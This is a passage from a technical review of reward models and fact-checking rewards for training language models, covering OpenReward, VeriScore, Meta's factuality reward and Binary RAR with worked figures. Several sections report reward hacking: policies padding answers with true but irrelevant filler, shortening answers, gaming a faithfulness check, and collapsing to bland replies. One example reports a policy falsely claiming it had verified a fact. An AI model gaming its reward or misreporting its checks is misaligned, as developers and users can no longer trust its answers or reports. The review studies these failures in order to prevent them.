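| RM-R1, retrained on the same pairs, no search | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenReward (7 billion parameters), with search | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

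OpenReward beat much larger models by a wide margin. But unlike them, it had trained on 27,000 pairs labeled by the same rule, so the fairest comparison is with RM-R1, a reward model that reasons in writing but cannot search. RM-R1 scored 54.2 percent as released and 68.0 percent after further training on OpenReward's pairs. The remaining 23-point gap with OpenReward is the best available estimate of what search adds, but it is imperfect because RM-R1 had already been through different training before it saw these pairs.

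OpenReward had a smaller advantage on two established benchmarks with other kinds of questions. It averaged 78.5 percent, compared with 70.5 for RM-R1 and 78.1 for RRM-7B, a reward model without search that was trained on 420,000 pairs.

### What OpenReward does for the trained policy

To test whether better verdicts produce a better policy, Hu and colleagues had OpenReward choose between answers in UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several answers each. They then trained the policy on these pairs of chosen and rejected answers with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one without scoring any new answers during training.

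| Policy with 7 billion parameters | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 39.0 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| Pairs chosen by RM-R1 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| Pairs chosen by OpenReward | 43.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

The policy gained about two points on average, one more than with RM-R1. It did not improve on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall and where one might expect a fact-checking judge to help most, though a smaller policy with 3 billion parameters gained two points there. In an earlier, broadly similar experiment, Sun and colleagues used their augmented reward model to filter a policy's training data, and the policy's tendency to invent details hardly changed.

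DPO also provides little evidence about reward hacking. OpenReward judged a fixed set of answers once, so the policy never had a chance to search for answers that fool OpenReward.

### Verdicts that do not need the evidence

The main doubt about all these systems is whether the reward model bases its verdicts on the evidence. Suppose the preferred answer is the more detailed one in 90 percent of training pairs. A reward model that considers only detail does best by scoring the more detailed answer log 9, or about 2.2 points, higher, because that gap corresponds to a 90 percent probability of being preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair widens the gap between its chosen and rejected answers with a gradient of size 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when all scores are equal. After the model has learned to reward detail, it is 0.1 for pairs where the more detailed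 answer is preferred and 0.9 for the rest, which averages 0.18. The training signal for learning to use the evidence has then fallen by almost two thirds, even if the evidence would settle every pair correctly. If detail predicted every label, the signal would shrink toward zero.

OpenReward's training has a similar gap. If all five attempts at a pair reach the right verdict, their rewards differ only in the bonus for tool use. GRPO then reinforces the attempts that searched, even if the model would have reached the same verdict from the writing alone.

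Several results suggest that a judge can predict many of OpenReward's labels from the writing alone. Without seeing any evidence, RM-R1 reached 68 percent, which is 18 points above guessing, compared with 41 points for OpenReward. Some of RM-R1's accuracy may come from knowledge of the subject, but the medical pairs suggest another cause. DeepSeek-V3.1 without search picked the "worse" answer in two thirds of them, so a judge that reversed its verdicts would score 67 percent. The two kinds of answer evidently differ in some way that a judge can detect without looking anything up. The difference may be a quality that DeepSeek favors but the labels mark as worse, such as a smooth general overview. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since no person checked them.

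One pair of answers that Hu and colleagues print shows how easy such a cue could be to spot. The question is about a method for sorting French literary texts by genre. One answer begins with an admission that the information provided does not cover the topic, and the other names the competition where researchers used the method. If answers written without the document often contain such admissions, a judge can learn to look for them instead of checking the facts.

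In another example, which the paper presents as a success, OpenReward compares two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It searches Wikipedia and finds material on Slavic influences, which it describes as consistent with the first answer. The reason it gives for preferring that answer, that it is more detailed and specific, has little to do with the search result.

The same problem is clearer in the Themis data, where most of the labels for weather questions could be predicted without the tool. These questions are about the weather in a given city on a given day, such as New York on June 24, 2023. A reward model with no access to weather records should do little better than guess, yet the one without tools ranked 83.5 percent of the answer pairs correctly. Even BERT-Large, a much older and smaller model, managed 80.4 percent. The models may have learned typical values for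 each city, or some trace of how the wrong answers were made.

Li and colleagues ran one direct test of whether Themis's scores follow its evidence. They took cases it had judged correctly and changed what the tool returned. For example, they changed a weather report for New York from "sunny" to "raining", which turned the correct answer into the wrong one. They report only a marginal drop in accuracy, so the scores mostly changed to match the altered evidence. This is the most encouraging result of its kind, but they give no figure for the drop, and the one example they describe is a simple lookup. The test doesn't show that the scores would follow a long web page that is only partly relevant to an answer.

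In another experiment, they dropped the loss on tool results, and accuracy fell from 93.3 to 90.9 percent. This version of Themis was not trained to predict the wording of the tool results but could still read them, so the drop does not measure the effect of removing the evidence.

No published test appears to delete OpenReward's search results, or swap them between questions, and then measure its verdicts again. Such a test would take few resources and could follow Kumar and colleagues' experiment with swapped sources.

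Altering passages, as with the weather report, could also produce better training pairs. A developer could write two biographies of the painter that are identical except for the birth year, 1871 in one and 1874 in the other. The developer would show the pair half the time with a passage that gives 1871 and half the time with an altered passage that gives 1874, and label the biography that matches the passage as the better one. The writing alone then can't predict the label more than half the time, so the reward model has to read the passage. But this also trains it to favor the response that matches the passage even when the passage is wrong.

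### Reward models for search agents in 2026

*Search-G1* (2026) applies these ideas to search agents, which are policies that look things up while answering. It estimates from the policy's internal activations whether the policy could have answered without searching, and how much its answer would change if the retrieved evidence were deleted. A correct answer earns extra reward for relying on the evidence only to the extent that the policy needed to search. The method checks the policy's use of evidence, but the same deletion could also be used to check a reward model like OpenReward.

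*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) goes further than the OpenReward experiments by using its reward model to score the policy's new answers during training. The reward model has 4 billion parameters and reached 83.9 percent accuracy on the benchmark built for it. The researchers then froze it and trained a policy twice its size against it. They caution that the rising reward during training shows only that the policy was learning to fit the reward model. To check whether the answers had improved, they had a separate, stronger judge score them.

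### Checklists written from search results

A reward model that searches has to decide for each pair what to look up and how much it matters. Some developers of deep-research systems, which write long reports from many web pages, make part of that decision in advance. For each question, a language model reads search results and writes a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A grader marks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. For the painter, the checklist might include his birth year, 1871, the name of his teacher and the city where he worked. If the items have equal weights, an answer that includes two of the three earns 0.67.

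Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI used this approach to train DR Tulu (November 2025), an open model for research reports. During training, they also added items to the list based on differences among the policy's recent answers, so that the list could include facts the policy had found and still separate good answers from bad ones.

Style has less influence on a specific item than on an overall preference, because a fluent biography that wrongly gives 1874 as the birth year still fails the item on the birth year. But the grader checks only what the list mentions, so the choice of facts matters a great deal, as it did when Kumar and colleagues' judge relied on a reference summary. A true and useful detail that is missing from the list adds nothing to the score, and a policy may learn to satisfy an item's wording without serving its purpose. False statements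 can also go unpenalized, such as an invented gold medal when no item mentions prizes. To catch them, the grader would have to check the statements in the answer itself.

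## Rewards that count supported claims

A claim-counting grader breaks the answer into short claims, searches for evidence on each one, labels each claim supported or unsupported, and computes a score from the totals. If the painter's biography states that he was born in 1874 and worked in Antwerp, the grader looks up the year and the city separately, and can accept one while rejecting the other.

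### Extracting and checking the claims

Researchers first developed this procedure to measure language models, not to train them. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts (short sentences with one piece of information each) and checked them against Wikipedia. The score, called *factual precision*, is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. InstructGPT scored 42 percent, ChatGPT 58 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71 percent.

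Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version in which a language model labels each fact. With ChatGPT as the checker, the estimate of InstructGPT's precision fell from 82 percent without retrieved passages to 48 percent with passages from Wikipedia, much closer to the annotators' 42 percent.

The automatic checker, however, could only label facts true or false. Annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the request, which they did for roughly 8 to 15 percent of facts, and those facts count against the system in the published percentages.

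SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) extended the procedure beyond biographies. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a setup that uses GPT-3.5 for the reading and Google Search for the evidence. SAFE rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and then determines whether each claim is relevant enough to check.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that this relevance check threw out claims worth checking, and that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and split single facts into several overlapping claims. Their method, VeriScore, skips opinions, advice and fiction and extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after to work out what words like "he" refer to. It then enters each claim into Google as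 a query, collects up to ten results, and uses a language model to decide whether they support the claim. Three raters who compared the two methods' claim lists preferred VeriScore's 93 percent of the time.

VeriScore's "unsupported" label seldom means that the evidence contradicts a claim. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55 percent supported and less than 3 percent contradicted. The other 42 percent were inconclusive, mostly because no result confirmed some part of the claim. Song and colleagues therefore merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category. A reward based on VeriScore therefore also penalizes true claims that no source confirms. (Binary RAR, a reward that penalizes only contradictions, avoids this, and Chen, Asai and colleagues use a VeriScore reward as a baseline for it.)

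### How a policy can inflate the score

The easiest way to raise factual precision is to write less. Suppose a policy has a 99 percent chance of getting the painter's nationality right and a 90 percent chance for every other fact it could mention. Its expected precision is highest if it states only the nationality. Min and colleagues warned that a model could score higher by giving fewer facts or by abstaining. In their data, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so stopping early would also raise precision.

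SAFE and VeriScore counter this with a measure of recall, which asks whether the answer contains enough supported claims. If F is the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims and K the number expected of a full answer, then

precision P = F/T, recall R = min(F/K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

With K set to 20, an answer with one true claim has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.05, so its F1@K is about 0.10. The score depends heavily on K, which has no obviously correct value. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still relies on VeriScore as its main measure, uses the median number of supported claims instead.

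Rewarding recall discourages very short answers, but any supported claim increases recall, even an obvious or repeated one. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted a ChatGPT model to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and then paraphrase it. The model wrote a "biography" stating that he is a professional football player, belongs to a squad and plays in a league. The researchers report that models trained to write this way easily exceed 80 percent factual precision while conveying almost no information.

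Jiang and colleagues' remedy, CORE, filters claims before they are fact-checked. It starts with a list of platitudes for the topic, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous", and gives each claim a weight of −log p, where p is the estimated probability that the claim is true given the platitudes. A claim with a p of 0.99 weighs 0.01, and one with a p of 0.05 weighs 3.0. CORE then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, so ten paraphrases count once. These two tests would not catch a detailed answer about the wrong subject, since its claims are neither obvious nor repeated, so the researchers add a separate relevance judgment.

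### Meta's reward for long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta turned VeriScore into a reward for reinforcement learning in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they released in August 2025 and revised in July 2026. Earlier projects had mostly used claim checking to choose fixed training pairs for DPO. Meta's grader instead scores new answers throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

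The paper describes two such weaknesses. Optimizing for factual precision alone teaches the policy to write much shorter answers, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty. (If each of 50 independent claims has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 8 percent.) Rewarding detail as well gives the policy an incentive to drift off topic. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. These are *filler claims*, meaning true, supported claims that do not address the question. VeriScore cannot penalize them because it does not check whether claims are relevant to the question.

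The final reward has a term for each of precision, detail and relevance:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

As before, F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the base model (the model from which training started) and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer scores −1 if it does not mark off its reasoning and final answer in the required format.

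Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also lowers the scores of very short answers. When every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 instead of 1, an answer with ten scores 0.91, and an answer with fifty scores 0.98. The logarithm in the detail term gives each further claim a smaller bonus than the last.

The judge for J is the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes its own answer to the question and picks the better of that answer and the policy's. It is instructed not to verify facts or be influenced by length. It could not verify facts reliably without evidence, but it may still detect that an answer about Leon Wildes is mostly about immigration law.

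The remaining obstacle was speed. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer because it processes sentences and claims largely one at a time. Chen and colleagues sent all the extraction requests for an answer at once, then ran the searches and checks in parallel. This cut the average to under five seconds, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running on 32 graphics processors. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also aimed to speed up VeriScore.

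### A worked example

Suppose we compare the rewards for three answers to a question about the painter, with λ set to 0.1. Answer A contains one claim, which is supported. Answer B contains 20 relevant claims, 18 of them supported. Answer C contains 20 supported claims, but 12 are about painting in general.

| Answer | Supported / all claims | F/(T + 1) | 0.1 · log(1 + F) | Total without relevance |
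|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one safe fact | 1 / 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B: detailed, two unsupported claims | 18 / 20 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 1.15 |
| C: mostly filler | 20 / 20 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.26 |

The short answer loses badly, but C beats B, the answer most readers would prefer. If the judge awards the relevance term only to B, B wins when μ is greater than the gap between them, about 0.105. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so C would still win narrowly. If λ were 0.01 or 0, the gap would shrink to about 0.096 or 0.095, and B would win just as narrowly.

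The same arithmetic shows why the reward encourages filler. Suppose the policy adds one more claim to answer B, with probability p of being supported. The precision term rises on average only if p is greater than its current value, 0.86. With the detail term at λ = 0.1, the extra claim raises the expected total reward if p is greater than about 0.77. The name of the painter's teacher may not reach that threshold, but a commonplace about oil paint easily will. The relevance term penalizes filler only when it changes the judge's preference, so a policy that already beats the base model's answer can add filler without penalty until then.

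### What training with this reward achieved

Chen and colleagues had a Llama 4 model write 7,000 requests for factual information to use as training questions. They used 3,000 for a preliminary stage in which the base model wrote ten answers to each question and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compared four answers per question.

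They then tested the policy on six sets of questions that call for long answers. They measured factual precision with the original VeriScore and used GPT-4o to compare the policy's answers with the base model's for helpfulness. The table shows averages over the six sets for different reward weights. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained policy's answer.

| Reward used in training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
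|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

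The paper's main results come from the policy trained for precision and relevance, without the detail term. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0 to 31.9 percent. Its answers contained 23 percent more supported claims than the base model's, and GPT-4o preferred them slightly more often.

The evidence for padding is strong. Training for precision and detail but not relevance gave the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues examined the resulting answers and found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both factual measures. A developer using only those measures would have chosen this policy. The problem returned when they increased λ to 0.1, even with the relevance term in place, as in the worked example, though the win rate stayed higher than with training for precision alone.

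The evidence for shortening is weaker. In this table, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer even after training for precision alone. The extra 1 in the denominator may partly explain this. Shortening did appear after the preliminary stage, which selected answers by precision alone and left the model with only 17.5 supported claims per answer.

Reinforcement learning's main advantage over training on fixed pairs was also in helpfulness. A version trained with DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached 67.8 percent precision, almost the same as the headline policy, but its win rate was only 37.8 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the DPO pairs were chosen without regard to relevance.

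The headline figures warrant caution for several reasons. The 54.4 percent win rate is an average of results ranging from 65 percent on LongFact, a set of questions about specific people, places and things, to 47 percent on the human-verified FACTORY questions. It indicates whether answers got worse overall, but doesn't measure how much filler they contain. A 2026 replication of the method, under the name FactGRPO, counts filler claims directly. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation, citing the cost, and they acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks because they used VeriScore both to train and to test it. They ran VeriScore with different models for training and testing, which reduces this risk but cannot remove errors built into the procedure, such as treating missing evidence as a failure.

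### Counting errors instead of successes

Basing the reward on the number of errors can discourage padding, because true filler earns nothing, but it again encourages leaving things out. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and describe their method, RLFKV, in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*. Their policy answers questions about stocks and funds from documents in its prompt. RLFKV breaks each answer into units with four parts: a company or other entity, a metric, a value and a date. The date matters because a correct figure for earnings per share becomes an error if the answer gives it the wrong date.

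A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model extracts the units and checks them against the documents. The reward is the average of two scores:

faithfulness = e^(−η · min(errors, γ))

informativeness = 1 if the answer has at least as many units as the base model's answer, otherwise 0

Here η sets how quickly the faithfulness score falls, and γ caps the number of errors that can lower it. If η were 0.5, one error would reduce the score from 1 to 0.61 and two to 0.37. The informativeness score prevents the policy from avoiding errors by writing less, although it counts units whether or not they are useful.

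Yin and colleagues trained two policies of about 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o grade each answer as fully correct (100 points), partly correct (60) or seriously wrong (0). Average faithfulness rose by 3.0 and 3.6 points on a public dataset, and by 3.1 and 1.6 points on one they built from real business questions. They also report higher faithfulness than when the reward was 1 for error-free answers and 0 for all others.

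Removing the informativeness score shortened answers by 1.1 to 1.5 units on average. On the public dataset, this made them shorter than the base model's answers. The Qwen policy's answers had 12.0 units, compared with 13.4 for its base model. On the business questions, answers remained slightly more detailed than the base model's. This kind of reward therefore does shorten answers, but the effect here was modest and depended on the questions. Even with the full reward, answers omitted information, and missing dates made up 55 percent of the remaining errors.

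### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Meta's reward examines only the final answer, so it does nothing to discourage unsupported claims in the reasoning that the policy writes first. In one example, the trained policy describes Bellevue Hospital in New York. Its answer leaves out the founder and the annual number of emergency visits that the base model had invented, and adds the street address. But in its reasoning, the policy writes that the address should be correct because it has "verified it before", although it had no search tool.

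Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score every sentence of the reasoning. Their method, FSPO, uses questions that come with relevant Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me think." The reward for the whole response is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. Responses with wrong answers can therefore receive different rewards, so GRPO still has a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong.

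FSPO also changes how GRPO applies the reward, which is normally the same for every word in a response. It reverses the update for supported sentences in below-average responses and for contradicted sentences in above-average ones. If the policy correctly states that the painter worked in Antwerp but then answers "1874", training can reinforce the sentence about Antwerp while discouraging the rest. The drawback is that a supported sentence gets this benefit even if it doesn't help answer the question.

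Li and Ng trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 of these questions and 8,000 math problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2 to 58.4 percent. Accuracy rose from 48.0 to 83.0 percent at recognizing correct answers in HaluEval, and from 65.2 to 89.5 percent on GSM8K's math problems. These figures compare the trained model with the original, so they include the effect of reinforcement learning in general. In Li and Ng's plots, FSPO also did better than GRPO with the answer reward alone and GRPO with the sentence scores added but no reversal, which suggests that the reversal itself helps.

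Rewards can also check whether a policy that searches while it reasons uses what the search returned. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Correctness* that Search-R1, a search agent trained only to give correct final answers, often ignored or misread its search results. Their method, VERITAS, adds a small reward when the reasoning after a search follows from the retrieved text. To supply this reward efficiently, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 examples labeled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 test cases.

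Averaged over seven sets of questions, the faithfulness of the reasoning to the search results rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 percent. The gain in correct answers is small but more trustworthy, because the same model supplied the reward and measured faithfulness, while the final answers were checked against stored answers.

Zhou and colleagues gave the faithfulness reward a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer, and found that larger weights reduced accuracy. They also withheld it for the first pass through the training data and then phased it in. When they applied it from the start, faithfulness rose to 0.766, but only 43.3 percent of answers were correct. They call this reward hacking, since the policy became better at satisfying the faithfulness check than at answering questions. Its accuracy was still about the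 same as Search-R1's, so applying the reward early eliminated most of the improvement over that model.

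## Rewards that reject any contradicted answer

A policy can raise a claim-counting reward by adding safe but unwanted statements. Binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) instead scores the whole answer 1 if the retrieved evidence contradicts nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. Chen, Asai and colleagues released the method in October 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

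### One check per answer

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4.1 picked out the prompts that call for checkable facts. Before training, the team ran a Google search for each prompt and stored up to ten web pages, so training needs no live searches. They dropped any prompt with fewer than three reliable pages.

The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, the system selects the eight best-matching passages from the stored pages, each up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It ranks passages with BM25, a standard formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reads the prompt, the answer and the passages, and returns a short reason and a score of 0 or 1.

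Under the verifier's instructions, a wrong date, name or cause counts as an error only if it conflicts with a passage. Omissions and claims that the passages never mention do not count. If the painter's biography gives 1874 and a passage gives 1871, the answer scores 0 however good the rest is. A claim that he won a gold medal does not lower the score if no passage discusses the medal.

Grading each answer with one call takes much less compute than extracting and checking every claim. A typical run has 2,000 steps with 16 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, or 256,000 answers to grade.

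This rule changes the ranking of the three sample answers used earlier to compare claim-counting rewards. Answer A (one safe fact) and answer C (mostly filler) both score 1. Answer B, the detailed one with two unsupported claims, scores 0 if a passage contradicts either claim and 1 if the passages address neither. Binary RAR therefore never ranks B above the other two, although most readers would prefer it. But filler no longer gives C an advantage, because it cannot raise a score that is already 1.

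Like factual precision, this reward gives the model an incentive to make fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of passing, an answer with five claims earns the reward 77 percent of the time, and one with 20 claims earns it 36 percent of the time.

The rule also gives no credit for partial improvement, so an answer with one error scores 0, the same as an answer with five. If each of the eight answers has a 10 percent chance of passing, all eight fail 43 percent of the time, and GRPO then has no reward differences to learn from.

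### Why accepted answers keep their relative odds

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that Binary RAR preserves a model's skills because it makes answers with errors less probable while leaving the distribution of error-free answers as it was. The argument rests on the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, for which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For a single prompt, the objective is

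J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Now define a policy π* by reweighting the starting model π₀:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z

If one substitutes this for r(y) in the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel, leaving

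J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

With a binary reward, the factor e^(r(y)/β) is e^(1/β) for every accepted answer and 1 for every rejected one. For two accepted answers y and y′, the factors cancel:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = π₀(y) / π₀(y′)

Suppose the starting model writes four versions of the painter's biography, and the verifier rejects only the one with 1874. The table gives the probability of each version before training and at the optimum for two values of β.

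| Biography | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, gives 1871 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Stiff, gives 1871 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Admits the year is unknown | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Fluent, gives 1874 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The fluent correct version stays twice as likely as the stiff one throughout. A claim-counting reward would change that ratio. If the fluent version scored 0.95 because no web page confirmed one of its true details, and the stiff version scored 1, the optimum would multiply the odds in favor of the stiff one by e^(0.05/β). At a β of 0.001, that factor is e⁵⁰, and the fluent version would almost never appear.

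*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same result by splitting the KL divergence into parts. One part measures the change in the total probability of correct answers, and the others measure changes within the correct and incorrect groups. Only the total affects the reward, so the way to earn a given reward with the smallest KL divergence is to keep the proportions within each group unchanged.

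How many accepted answers the optimum contains depends on β and on the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the relation. If A is the share of the starting model's answers that the verifier accepts, then

share accepted at the optimum = A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β))

Raising the share of accepted answers from 10 to 90 percent requires a β of about 0.23, and raising it from 50 to 90 percent requires about 0.45. In theory, some rejected answers always remain, but at a β of 0.001 the factor e^(1/β) has more than 400 digits, so their share is effectively zero.

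The proof covers less than "preserved skills" might suggest. All answers the verifier accepts keep their odds relative to one another, so a biography with the invented medal becomes more probable by the same factor as a true one. The mix of lengths can also shift. If half the starting answers have five claims and half have 20, with the pass rates of 77 and 36 percent from above, the short answers' share grows from 50 to 68 percent at a very small β, even though the relative odds among accepted answers stay the same.

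The proof also treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for biographies and algebra. Training on one can therefore make the model worse at the other, and only testing can show whether it has.

### Results on Qwen3 models

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained 8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They measured long-form hallucination as the share of unsupported claims in biographies and in answers about entities that are often obscure (WildHallucinations). Short-form hallucination is the share of questions the model answers wrongly on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval measures helpfulness by an LLM judge's preferences, adjusted for length. The last column averages ten benchmarks of general ability, including AlpacaEval. All figures are percentages for the larger model.

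| Reward used in training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| LLM judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training against an LLM judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1. Such a small difference in reward does little to train a policy to avoid errors.

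Binary RAR has a modest advantage over VeriScore on long answers for this model, and nearly all of it comes from the biographies, where the hallucination rate is 45.8 percent under Binary RAR and 51.7 percent under VeriScore. On WildHallucinations the rates are nearly equal, at 29.2 and 29.5 percent. The gap is wider for the 4-billion-parameter model, which averages 37.7 percent under Binary RAR and 46.9 percent under VeriScore.

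The team stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because longer training harmed the model's other abilities. More steps might have reduced hallucination further. However, the long-form test extracted and verified claims with the same prompts as the VeriScore reward, which should have favored the policy trained on that reward in the comparison.

The difference in helpfulness is much clearer. VeriScore training lowered the larger model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by 0.8. In the sample answers the team compared, the VeriScore policy tended to write general, superficial descriptions where the Binary RAR policy gave details. The team attributes the VeriScore drop to reward hacking, through statements that were true but irrelevant or trivially true.

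Mathematics and coding scores hardly changed under VeriScore or Binary RAR. The team attributes this to training prompts that had little to do with those subjects. For the same reason, these benchmarks are a weak test of the argument about preserved odds. On IFEval, however, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the larger model's score fell from 87.2 to 85.2 percent with Binary RAR and rose to 88.7 percent with VeriScore.

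Binary RAR shortened answers. The larger model's biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Each biography therefore had about 16 fewer unsupported claims, which is the best evidence that the policy learned which of its claims were unreliable. These counts don't show whether the policy replaced some specific facts with vaguer ones, although the steady AlpacaEval score suggests that any loss of detail was small in ordinary chat.

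### Very short answers under a weak KL penalty

When the team set β to 0.001, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers, which lowered both the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval win rate. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The result at 0.001 contradicts the claim, in the summary for general readers published with the conference paper, that models cannot cheat this reward with vaguer or shorter answers.

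The value that failed, 0.001, is the one the paper lists for the 8-billion-parameter model in its main experiments, where that model kept its AlpacaEval score. The paper's discussion of the test does not name the model used. It was probably the smaller one, since otherwise the test and the main result would conflict. If so, the safe value differs between two models of the same family, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error for each new model.

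The optimal policy is practically the same at both settings of β. In each case it is the starting model with its rejected answers removed, because the factor e^(1/β) still has 145 digits at 0.003. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the penalty weaker still, since the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is never above one half. The exact optimum therefore cannot explain why this small change in β mattered, and the collapse into short answers must come from how training falls short of that optimum.

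Dymetman's explanation is that a language model may be unable to represent its original distribution of answers with only the errors removed, because it writes one token at a time and whether an early word is acceptable can depend on words much later. Repeating a few safe answers is far easier to learn. When β is small, any gain in the share of accepted answers outweighs almost any departure from the starting model, so training moves toward those few answers.

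He demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last digits match. The policy is restricted so that its choice of the third digit can depend only on the second. At a β of 0.2, the best policy found puts 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it puts 97 percent on 000 alone. With its rejected sequences removed, the starting model would put about half its probability on the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. A less extreme policy, much closer to that ideal, was available under the same restriction, but the objective did not select it. Removing the restriction did not prevent the collapse at small β, because gradient training still steered the policy toward a few sequences.

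A toy example with 27 possible outputs proves little about a model with billions of parameters, and Dymetman presents the general claim as a qualitative prediction. The prediction does fit what happened to Binary RAR at the weaker penalty, if a short, bland answer is the easiest way to avoid contradiction. It also points to a possible loss of variety, which the benchmarks don't measure. AlpacaEval grades the quality of an answer, so a policy's good answers could become much less varied without scoring lower.

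### Three similar rewards that failed

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested three alternative rewards to find out which features of the original mattered. The policy could exploit each alternative.

*Binary VeriScore* gives 1 if at least about half of an answer's claims have support, and 0 otherwise. The reward remained sensitive to style, and general usefulness declined. This is unsurprising, since an answer just below the threshold can pass by adding supported filler. For example, if 9 of an answer's 20 claims have support, adding two safe claims makes it 11 of 22, or half.

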